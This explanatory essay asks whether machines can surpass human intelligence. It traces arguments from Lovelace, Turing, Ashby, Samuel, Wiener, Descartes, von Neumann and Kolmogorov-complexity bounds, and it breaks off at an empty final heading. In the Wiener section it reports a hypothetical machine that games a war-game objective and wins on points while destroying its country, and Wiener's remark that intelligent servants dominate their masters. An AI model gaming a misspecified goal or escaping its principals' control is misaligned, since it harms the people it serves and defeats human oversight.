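# Can Machines Exceed Human Intelligence? Arguments for and Against a Ceiling

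## What would it mean for a machine to exceed human intelligence?

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the 1840s over whether a machine can become more intelligent than the people who build it. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer planned by Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace argued that such a machine could do only what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing disputed this in 1950. Later writers gave other reasons to expect a ceiling, for example that people cannot improve on a mind they do not understand, or that a program trained on human writing cannot be better than the writers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level machines within a decade, and they ask what would come after.

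Much of the disagreement over whether machines will pass "human level" comes from the term itself, because people who use it often have different humans and different tasks in mind.

### Human level

Human level means matching a specified human standard on specified tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system that reaches this level across a broad range of tasks. Genewein and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use the median person of today as the standard, and most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and excludes the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by the evaluation organisation METR, requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which tests job performance more than intelligence.

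The research group AI Impacts (2022) uses a stricter standard, under which a human-level system must match any chosen person at any task. This means matching the best performer at each task, so no individual human is at human level. No surgeon, for example, is also a Go champion and a first-rate translator of Sanskrit. Only the human population as a whole meets the standard.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more practical comparison, in which the AI system and a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education do the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks cover ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the system's score for each faculty is the share of the sample it outperforms. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample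 in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone. The paper acknowledges that even this result would not settle a comparison with the best people alive, because a practical sample is unlikely to include them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point because human populations vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. This objection is correct when the phrase is used without qualification, but it is much weaker when a comparison specifies the people and the tasks. Comparing performance task by task also does not require intelligence to lie on a single scale.

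### Superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which describes such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition does not require this explosion. A machine that surpassed the best human minds and then improved slowly, or not at all, would still show that machine intelligence has no ceiling at the human level.

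The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) applied it to an intellect that greatly surpasses even the most gifted people in practically every field, from science to dealing with other people and judging wisely. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

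Other writers set different thresholds. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for a system as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could never lose, since they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

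Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways in which an intellect might go beyond ours, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* sets out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It suits problems that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
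- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, as people do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than a person at ordinary work.

According to Bostrom, any of these forms could eventually build the others. Writers disagree about whether all three count as exceeding human intelligence. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a human mind running a thousand times faster would be no more intelligent, though it would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours. Even if no machine ever had a better idea than the best human idea, that would not imply a limit on speed or numbers, and those alone might be enough to outperform every human institution.

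### A calculator, a chess engine and a chatbot

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than the average person, the best person at mental arithmetic, or a roomful of people with pencils. Hardly anyone takes this as a sign of superior intelligence, because the calculator can do almost nothing else.

Chess once seemed different because people regarded it as a test of thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites this as an early example of superhuman performance on a single task. The report also lists the board games Go and shogi, and the prediction of a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. These results are also narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as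 superhuman at that game but not competent at anything else. The terms "superhuman" and "competent" come from a scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the scale, a competent system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and a superhuman one outperforms all of them.

A single win is weaker evidence of superior intelligence than consistent wins. Good pointed out in 1965 that a chess program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes systems that beat all humans by a significant margin from systems that beat all humans most of the time. He also allows for tasks that have a best possible result. For example, no amount of intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always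 force a draw. A superintelligence therefore has to be either far better than people at a task or as good as possible at it.

Chatbots are hard to compare with humans because their abilities are broad but uneven. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. It earned full marks, set at the level of an educated adult, for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have since overtaken GPT-5 but remain uneven. Genewein and colleagues describe the models of 2026 as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. The same system can outperform the average person on most written examinations and recall a wider range of facts than any individual, yet fall well short of what an organised field of researchers achieves in a decade. Two people can therefore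 agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system exceeds human intelligence.

Tools complicate matters further, because today's chatbots may run programs or search the web while they work. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They accept the awkward implication that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

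### How a language model is made and used

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next.

Developers first set the model's parameters by pretraining. They run the model on an enormous body of mostly human writing, and at each point they compare its probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. It is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

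This rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text, mistakes included. Suppose seven in ten passages beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and three in ten with Sydney. A model gets the lowest average penalty by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, although Sydney is wrong.

To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the model outputs Sydney three times in ten. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of Canberra rises to about 0.84, and at *T* = 0.1 it is above 0.999. Changing the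 temperature does not change the model's parameters. If most of the writers had believed that Sydney was the capital, a low temperature would have made the model wrong nearly every time.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good replies to requests, so that it answers. Developers also commonly adjust the model according to which of several replies people prefer. At each stage, the standard comes from human writing or judgement.

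Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a different standard. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by running tests on code or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. Training then changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. People usually supply the problems and the checking program, but nobody has to supply or even know a solution. The attempts still come from a model shaped by human text.

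A trained model can do better when it uses more computation to answer, which Genewein and colleagues call test-time scaling. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, or the software running it may collect many answers and keep the most common one or one that passes a check. A test score therefore describes a model running with a particular sampling temperature, set of tools and amount of computation.

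### Five claims about a ceiling

People who argue that machines cannot exceed human intelligence point to different obstacles, so a good reply to one argument can leave another unanswered. For example, a chess program that beats its own programmers is evidence against the claim that designers set the limit, but if it never trained on human games, it is not evidence against the claim that systems trained on human work cannot surpass that work.

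The *designer limit* is the claim that a machine cannot do more than its designers know how to do. A machine would refute this claim by reliably doing something its designers could neither do nor explain how to do. Whether Deep Blue already did so depends on what "know how" covers. None of its engineers could have beaten Kasparov, but they knew how to write a program that searches through chess positions.

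The *understanding limit* is the claim that people cannot build something smarter than the brain because they cannot understand the brain. Building such a machine without first explaining how the brain works would refute this claim. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding more about the brain, thought, or both. This makes understanding a step toward building the machine, and a limit only for those who think that step is impossible.

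Another claim is that *minds do something no computer can do*. Chalmers cites J. R. Lucas, who used Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove, to argue that humans surpass any machine. He also cites Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computation can emulate human thinking. A computer that did what was said to be impossible would refute such a claim. Other philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a machine might match all human behaviour and still lack a mind. That position puts no limit on performance, so no performance could refute it. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, and any definition of human level based on performance does the same.

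The *source limit*, which applies only to machines that learn, is the claim that they cannot be better than the people or data they learned from. A trained system would refute this by scoring higher than every one of its sources, not just their average, on the same tasks and by more than luck. The stage of training also matters, because someone might accept the limit for pretraining on human text but reject it for reinforcement learning, where a checking program supplies the score.

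The *upper limit* is the claim that human intelligence is already near the most that is possible or useful. Any system, living or artificial, that far outperformed the best people across a wide range of important tasks would refute it. AI Impacts grants that the claim is true of some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly, and choosing lunch from a menu, where greater intelligence would help little. In Go, however, it turned out to be possible to play better than the best humans. Unlike the other four claims, this one does not depend on how the machine is built. Its defenders can give up the other four and still hold this one, provided that machines surpass us only by a small margin or at things of little use.

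## Can a machine do more than its designers know how to do?

The best-known source of the designer limit is a paragraph that Ada Lovelace published in 1843. A year earlier, the military engineer Luigi Menabrea had described Charles Babbage's plans for the Analytical Engine in a French-language journal. Lovelace translated his article into English and added seven notes of her own, lettered A to G. Note G gives a step-by-step procedure for the engine to calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many branches of mathematics. People now call this procedure the first computer program, and *Reading Note G*, an article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, discusses it under that name. Babbage never finished the engine, so Lovelace was writing about what it would be able to do.

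### What Lovelace claimed

*Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the passage in which Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the Analytical Engine's powers. She then denied that the engine could create anything of its own. She wrote that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths.

Later writers often restated Lovelace's remark about orders as the claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Without it, the sentence describes an ability and sets no limit. But her remarks just before and after it do set a limit, so the missing word does not settle what she believed.

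How strict Lovelace's limit is depends on what people must know before they can give a machine an order. Note A of her *Notes by the Translator* compares the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, a calculator that could only add. The Difference Engine needed starting figures that a person had already worked out, while the Analytical Engine would need only the right sequence of operations, even if nobody had carried them out before. Lovelace compared the work of preparing its punched cards to capital that brings in a much larger return. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form the mechanism could use.

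Lovelace's limit therefore concerned methods. Someone had to know a procedure for reaching a result, but she did not claim that people would know the result in advance. She accepted that the cards might contain wrong orders, in which case the engine would do something nobody intended. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes a passage in which she also expects the engine to advance mathematics indirectly, because people would have to rearrange their formulas to suit it and would then see them in a new light. She did not discuss machines that change their own procedures as they run, which are the subject of most of the later argument.

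### Turing's replies

Lovelace's remark is one of nine objections to thinking machines that Turing tried to answer. He began by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that her words fitted the machines of her time but did not rule out a machine that could learn. Turing added that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves in steps between distinct states. The Analytical Engine was a digital computer, so if any such machine can think for itself, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so too. This argument leaves open whether any such machine can, but it means that Lovelace could not have found the limit by inspecting Babbage's design, because with enough storage the same design could run any program written later.

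Another form of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This is weak evidence by itself, because dice and faulty cars surprise people too. A result has to be good as well as unexpected to refute the designer limit. But Turing also pointed out that the objection rests on a false assumption, that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

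An example from elsewhere in his paper illustrates the mistake. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, then 52, and so on. Arithmetic determines the answer before the program runs, but the programmer does not know it until the program stops at 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). The programmer could have found this number by hand in a few minutes, but nobody could complete a search of a trillion steps that way.

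A defender of the designer limit can accept all this, because the programmer still knew how to find the number, and Lovelace required only that the method be known. Turing's more serious reply was to propose a machine whose makers would not know the method either.

Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation might need up to a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years, even if they never had to discard any work. To avoid this work, he suggested writing a much simpler program, similar to the mind of a child, and educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and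 try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because the experimenter could work out the cause of a weakness and choose a change that might fix it.

Turing thought that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer tried to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The designers would know how to build and teach a learning machine without knowing the procedure it ended up with.

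By 1950, Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the teaching would be very slow.

Turing also compared minds with an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are below critical size, so an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are above it and can turn a single idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads to an average of 0.9 further ideas, one idea produces an average of ten in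 all, counting itself, before the process stops, but if each leads to 1.1, the expected total has no limit.

On Lovelace's account, a machine is like an atomic pile below critical size, or a piano string that sounds when the hammer hits it and then falls silent. Turing asked whether someone could make a machine above critical size. He did not claim to have shown that this was possible, and he classed the comparison among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. The comparison also concerns only the number of ideas. A machine could keep producing new ideas without ever producing a good one, unless something sorted the good from the bad.

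### Ashby's chess player

In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built machines to study how the brain adapts, tried to explain where the sorting could come from.

Suppose the designer gives the machine a rule for every position, naming the move he thinks best. The machine will never get tired or overlook a rule, but it will never choose a better move than he would have, because he does not know the better moves and so cannot put them in the rules. Ashby's remedy was to let the machine vary its play at random. Most of the variations would be bad, but some would be better than anything the designer could have written down. The machine would keep the variations that led to wins and drop those that led to losses.

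Roger Conant, who edited Ashby's papers in 1981, made the general point in his introduction to the group headed *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He argued that a machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put into it, because the environment contributes the rest. For a chess machine, the rest comes from the rules and the opponents, since bad moves tend to lose games whether or not the designer knows they are bad.

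When Ashby discussed the argument in 1952, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. A random source produces good and bad moves alike, so a machine cannot learn from it how to play. Bigelow was right, but Ashby's conclusion still holds because the machine gets its information from wins and losses. Bigelow then asked instead whether the machine can gather statistics faster than its maker can. This is a better question, because the designer learns from wins and losses too. The result of one game gives very little information about which moves were good, so a learner needs a great many games. If a person plays 10,000 games in a lifetime and a machine plays 1,000 a day, the machine will have played more after eleven days.

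In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He answered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. He compared the objector to a medieval engineer familiar with levers and pulleys, who might have said that no machine could put out more work than its operator put in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. This does not violate conservation of energy, because the stoker uses a little of his own energy to release the much larger amount in the coal.

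Ashby thought that a designer could do the same with selection, which he considered the essential part of intelligence. Producing possible answers is easy. He calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, they spell out any given short equation over a hundred thousand times a second. They spell out false equations just as often, whereas a mathematician rejects the false ones.

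He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Both have picked out the same plumber, but the man's one-bit selection led his secretary to make a much larger one.

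The secretary can make the larger selection only because somebody compiled the directory. Without it she would have to dial numbers at random and ask whoever answered whether he was the plumber, which would work eventually because she could recognise the right answer. A machine that searches for answers its designer does not know has no directory either, so it needs a reliable test, just as the stoker needs coal. In chess the rules provide that test. Ashby hoped to solve social and economic problems this way, for example by finding a form of organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. Nobody can try out thousands of societies, so he proposed searching in a model, and the results would be only as good as the model.

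Ashby had built a small machine, the Homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the centre, the machine tried new internal settings until they did. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing in detail which would work.

He took most seriously the objection that a search might take too long. Assuming ten men on each side with six possible moves each, he estimated that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves in a chess position, allowing for the opponent's two replies. This figure is far too high, because he multiplied together the options of all ten men, as if they all moved on every turn. Only one man moves per turn, which gives about 60 choices per turn and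 13 million sequences of four turns, and the machine could test those in thirteen seconds. But each further turn multiplies the number of sequences by 60, so no machine could search an entire game this way.

Ashby's main answer was to divide the problem into parts. Suppose a solution has a thousand parts, with a hundred options for each. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any machine to try. If the searcher can judge each part separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little more than a day at one trial a second. Many practical problems can be divided at least partly, but the only way to find out how far a particular problem can be divided is to study it.

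### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, applied a similar method to checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time is enough for a computer to learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked several moves ahead, assumed that each player would make the best move available, and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum:

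score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces one side has or how freely its pieces can move. The size of each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts, and the sign sets whether it counts as good or bad.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. With rote learning, the program saved each position it encountered along with the score it had calculated for it. If a saved position later came up at the end of a line of play, its score already included some looking ahead, so the program in effect searched further than before. The program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. A program that finds two ways to win has no reason to choose the quicker one, and may never win. Samuel therefore lowered a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it. After saving 53,000 positions, the program played like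 a better-than-average novice. Rote learning helped most in openings and endings and did little for the middle of the game.

With the other method, which Samuel called learning by generalisation, the program adjusted its own weights by playing against a copy of itself, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. Version B kept the same weights for a whole game. Version A changed its weights after each move to bring its immediate score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. If A won, B took over A's weights. If A lost, the program made an arbitrary change to A's weights and the contest continued.

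In Ashby's terms, Samuel provided the rules of checkers, a sense of direction and a list of features that people thought had something to do with the game. He described the list as redundant and incomplete, and he left the program to find out how much each feature mattered (its weight) and which side it favoured (its sign).

Good amateurs who played against the version that learned by generalisation called it "tricky but beatable", according to the notes that accompany Samuel's paper. It was good in the middle of the game and weak in the opening and the ending. The program was far from beating the best human players, but it had overtaken Samuel, and the designer limit concerns only whether a machine can surpass its designer. A defender of the limit could answer that the program was still limited by Samuel's list of features, even if it was no longer limited by his skill at the game. That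 would be a real restriction on this program, but later programs that taught themselves Go from its rules did not need such a list.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He saw the checkers program as evidence against the common view that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He wrote that the program needed 10 to 20 hours to overtake its programmer, somewhat longer than Samuel had reported. People who had played against it told him that it showed originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave to different features.

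Wiener still thought that, for a long time, the brain would be better than machines at some level of thinking. He also allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can make. But understanding it might take them longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps by years or generations. They might then understand it too late to prevent harm, like a driver who realises what his car is doing only after it has hit a wall.

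Samuel, who had built a program that outplayed him, replied in the same journal in September with an article he called a refutation. He defended the view that Wiener had attacked. A machine is not a genie and has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified, or others derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that it cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

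The two men agreed about what had happened in the checkers games but disagreed about what counts as putting something into a machine. If everything that follows from the program counts, then Samuel's statement is true of every computer but sets no limit on how well one can play. The statement would limit the machine if only what the programmer knew counted, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because it beat him using weights that he did not know and so had not put in.

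People who use the argument to set a ceiling wrongly conclude, from the fact that a program determines its output, that the programmer must already know that output or be able to produce it. Samuel's program shows how large the gap can be between writing a program and knowing or producing its output. His computer, an IBM 704, could do up to 12,000 additions a second, or about 350 million in eight hours. A person doing one addition every ten seconds, without stopping to eat or sleep, would need about 110 years to do as many. The program and the games it played determined all the final weights, but Samuel could learn them only by running the program.

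Samuel's point about magic does not close this gap either. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), Ashby had already disputed the common belief that a system which obeys fixed laws cannot reorganise itself and change its behaviour. He thought that the nervous system obeys fixed laws and still reorganises itself. Turing doubted that anyone could be sure his own original work had not grown from what he was taught. A student who surpasses her teachers got her abilities from her genes, education and experience, and nobody concludes that she can do only what her teachers could. Samuel may have been right that people have a will and machines do not, but we cannot infer from that difference who will win at checkers.

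A popular form of the argument compares the computer to an obedient slave, a comparison that Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation disputed in the early 1960s. Obedience limits what a machine can do only when the orders are specific, such as "Move this piece to that square." An order like "Change your weights until you win more often" leaves almost every choice to the machine, which may obey it perfectly and end up playing better than the person who gave it. Wiener used the same comparison to argue that people contradict themselves when they want a slave to be both intelligent and submissive, because complete intelligence is incompatible with complete submission. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. His argument assumes that a machine could have wishes of its own, which Samuel denied.

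Wiener had another example that needs no such assumption. Suppose a machine learns to fight a war by playing war games, and the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants. The machine might find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Every intention in the machine would come from its programmers, as Samuel said, yet no programmer would have intended or foreseen the result.

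Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In a 1981 comment, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He also criticised Wiener for having been too pessimistic about computers in 1952, when Wiener took tasks that were merely difficult for machines to be impossible. In another version of the comment, Samuel granted that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to require humans. This did not contradict his 1960 reply, in which he had denied that machines have a will of their own. To build a machine that could outplay him, Samuel only had to know how to make it learn and how to tell a win from a loss, and he could do both without being very good at checkers.

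## Is there a law that nothing can make something more complex than itself?

When Samuel wrote that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, he restated a much older idea, that a cause must be at least as great as its effect. If this were a law, it would set a ceiling for every machine, including those that learn. Several people have proposed such laws, and some are theorems with correct proofs. People dispute what these theorems measure and whether a limit on that quantity is also a limit on intelligence.

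### Descartes's causal principle

René Descartes stated the idea in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). He thought it obvious that a complete cause contains at least as much reality as its effect, since the effect has nowhere else to get its reality from. He argued from this that God exists, because he had an idea of an infinite being and did not think a finite mind could be its source.

Descartes held that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. In his view, God, an infinite substance, has the most reality. Finite substances such as stones and minds have less, and properties such as shape have the least, because they depend on the things that have them. This scale doesn't measure complexity or skill, so an abacus and a supercomputer rank equally, and skill at chess ranks below both because it is a property. A poor chess player who built a brilliant chess machine would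 therefore not break Descartes's rule. Anyone who wants to derive a ceiling for machines from the rule has to replace "reality" with "intelligence" or "complexity", and the altered principle needs its own argument.

Marin Mersenne, who collected objections for Descartes to answer, passed on the objection that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants although they are not alive. Descartes replied that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did have one, sun, rain and earth could not be their complete cause. This reply makes the principle very hard to test, because whenever an effect seems greater than its cause, a defender can say that the critic has overlooked part of the cause.

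Mersenne was wrong about the biology, since flies hatch from eggs. However, evolution supports his objection, because over billions of years lifeless matter gave rise to flies, plants and people. A defender of the law can still count the whole environment as part of the cause. But then a learning machine's designers are not its complete cause either, because the world it learns from is also part of the cause.

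### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann considered this question in the last of five lectures from December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks. He described two opposite conclusions that each seem obvious. The first is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it plus rules for assembling it. The second is that complication need not shrink, because living things reproduce without getting simpler, and today's organisms descend from ancestors so simple that they could hardly have contained a description of today's organisms.

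Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complication could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. Above the threshold, the process could become "explosive", much like Turing's atomic pile above critical size. By "complication", von Neumann meant how difficult and involved an object's operations are, but he admitted that nobody could yet define or measure this, so he counted parts as a crude substitute. He guessed that the threshold would lie in the millions of parts if machines were built from one or two dozen types of simple part, such as girders, muscles, switches, and devices that weld or cut.

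*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains von Neumann's design for a machine that builds its own equal. One device reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. Another copies the description without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a text in any language. A controller runs both devices and attaches the copy to the new machine, which can then do the same. The description has to cover these devices but not itself, because the copier duplicates it. This avoids an apparent regress in which the machine would need a complete description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end. Cells also both read DNA as instructions and copy it, though von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew DNA's structure.

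Suppose the description also covers an extra device, such as an arm, and an error changes that part of the description. The offspring will have a different arm but will still be able to reproduce, and it will pass the change on. If the parent's arm changed but the description did not, the offspring would not inherit the change.

This scheme disproves the claim that a machine's products must always be simpler than the machine, but it is weaker evidence that they will get better. A faithful copy only equals the original, and most errors in a description are harmful, so ability grows only if something preserves the rare improvements. Survival does this in nature, and winning did it in Ashby's chess machine. Von Neumann said his claims would remain vague until someone defined complication correctly.

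### How much complexity a closed program can gain

In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and other mathematicians found one exact definition of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them.

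If a program *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *x* or *f*. The reason is simple. One way to describe the output is to give the input and the program, with a short instruction to run one on the other.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which programs make themselves more intelligent. The programs had to work out for themselves how to improve, so he ruled out those that change at random and are selected by an outside test, and those that receive outside information about how to do so.

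Under these conditions the inequality leads to a very tight limit. If the program uses no randomness, then its starting state and the number of steps it has run determine everything in its memory. Anyone who has the starting program therefore needs only the number *n* to reconstruct its state after *n* steps. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or a little more if the code must also mark where the number ends:

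K(state after *n* steps) ≤ K(starting program) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + *c*

After a billion billion steps, the program can have gained at most the constant plus about 72 bits, slightly less than the 80 bits that ten letters of ordinary computer text take up.

Even so, a machine can make something more complex than itself. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each copy. The series never ends, and every copy is different. Only finitely many programs are as short as the original, so some later copies must be more complex. Their complexity grows at about the rate the formula permits, because storing the model number *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. But a longer model number does not make a machine more intelligent.

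Ability can also grow a lot while complexity hardly changes. Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against a copy of itself. His computer could carry out only about 350 million additions in eight hours, so if nothing came in from outside during those games, the version that could beat Samuel was at most about 40 bits more complex, plus the constant, than the version that could not.

This is possible because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. A program that finds the best chess move by searching every possible game is short, but no computer could finish the search. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity* gives a more general example. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, has a fixed length but can simulate a program of any complexity supplied to it as data. The commenter concludes that the argument against self-improvement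 amounts to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate. That may be true if computing time is unlimited, but the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

Mahoney announced a simple self-improving program in September 2008. In the exchange *Re: A model of RSI* (2008), a reader named Denis objected that a program only seems to rewrite itself, because one can always describe it as a fixed program whose data change. He may be right, but the choice of description doesn't change what the computer can do. Part of the confusion comes from the word "complexity". Yudkowsky warns in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it suggests an enormous machine with too many gears to follow, whereas the mathematical term refers to the length of a program.

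The limit also disappears once a machine takes in information from outside. The term K(*x*) in the first inequality covers this input. A camera can send a computer a million bits a second, and although much of that will be repetition, a fraction of a second of footage could still add more complexity than a closed program could gain in a billion billion steps.

People are in the same position. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. Von Neumann thought human memory must have room for more than ten billion bits. He also mentioned estimates as high as 10¹⁵, though he had little faith in them. If the higher figure is even roughly right, an adult can remember far more than the genome could have specified, and the rest has to come from experience.

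### Why a general predictor must be complex

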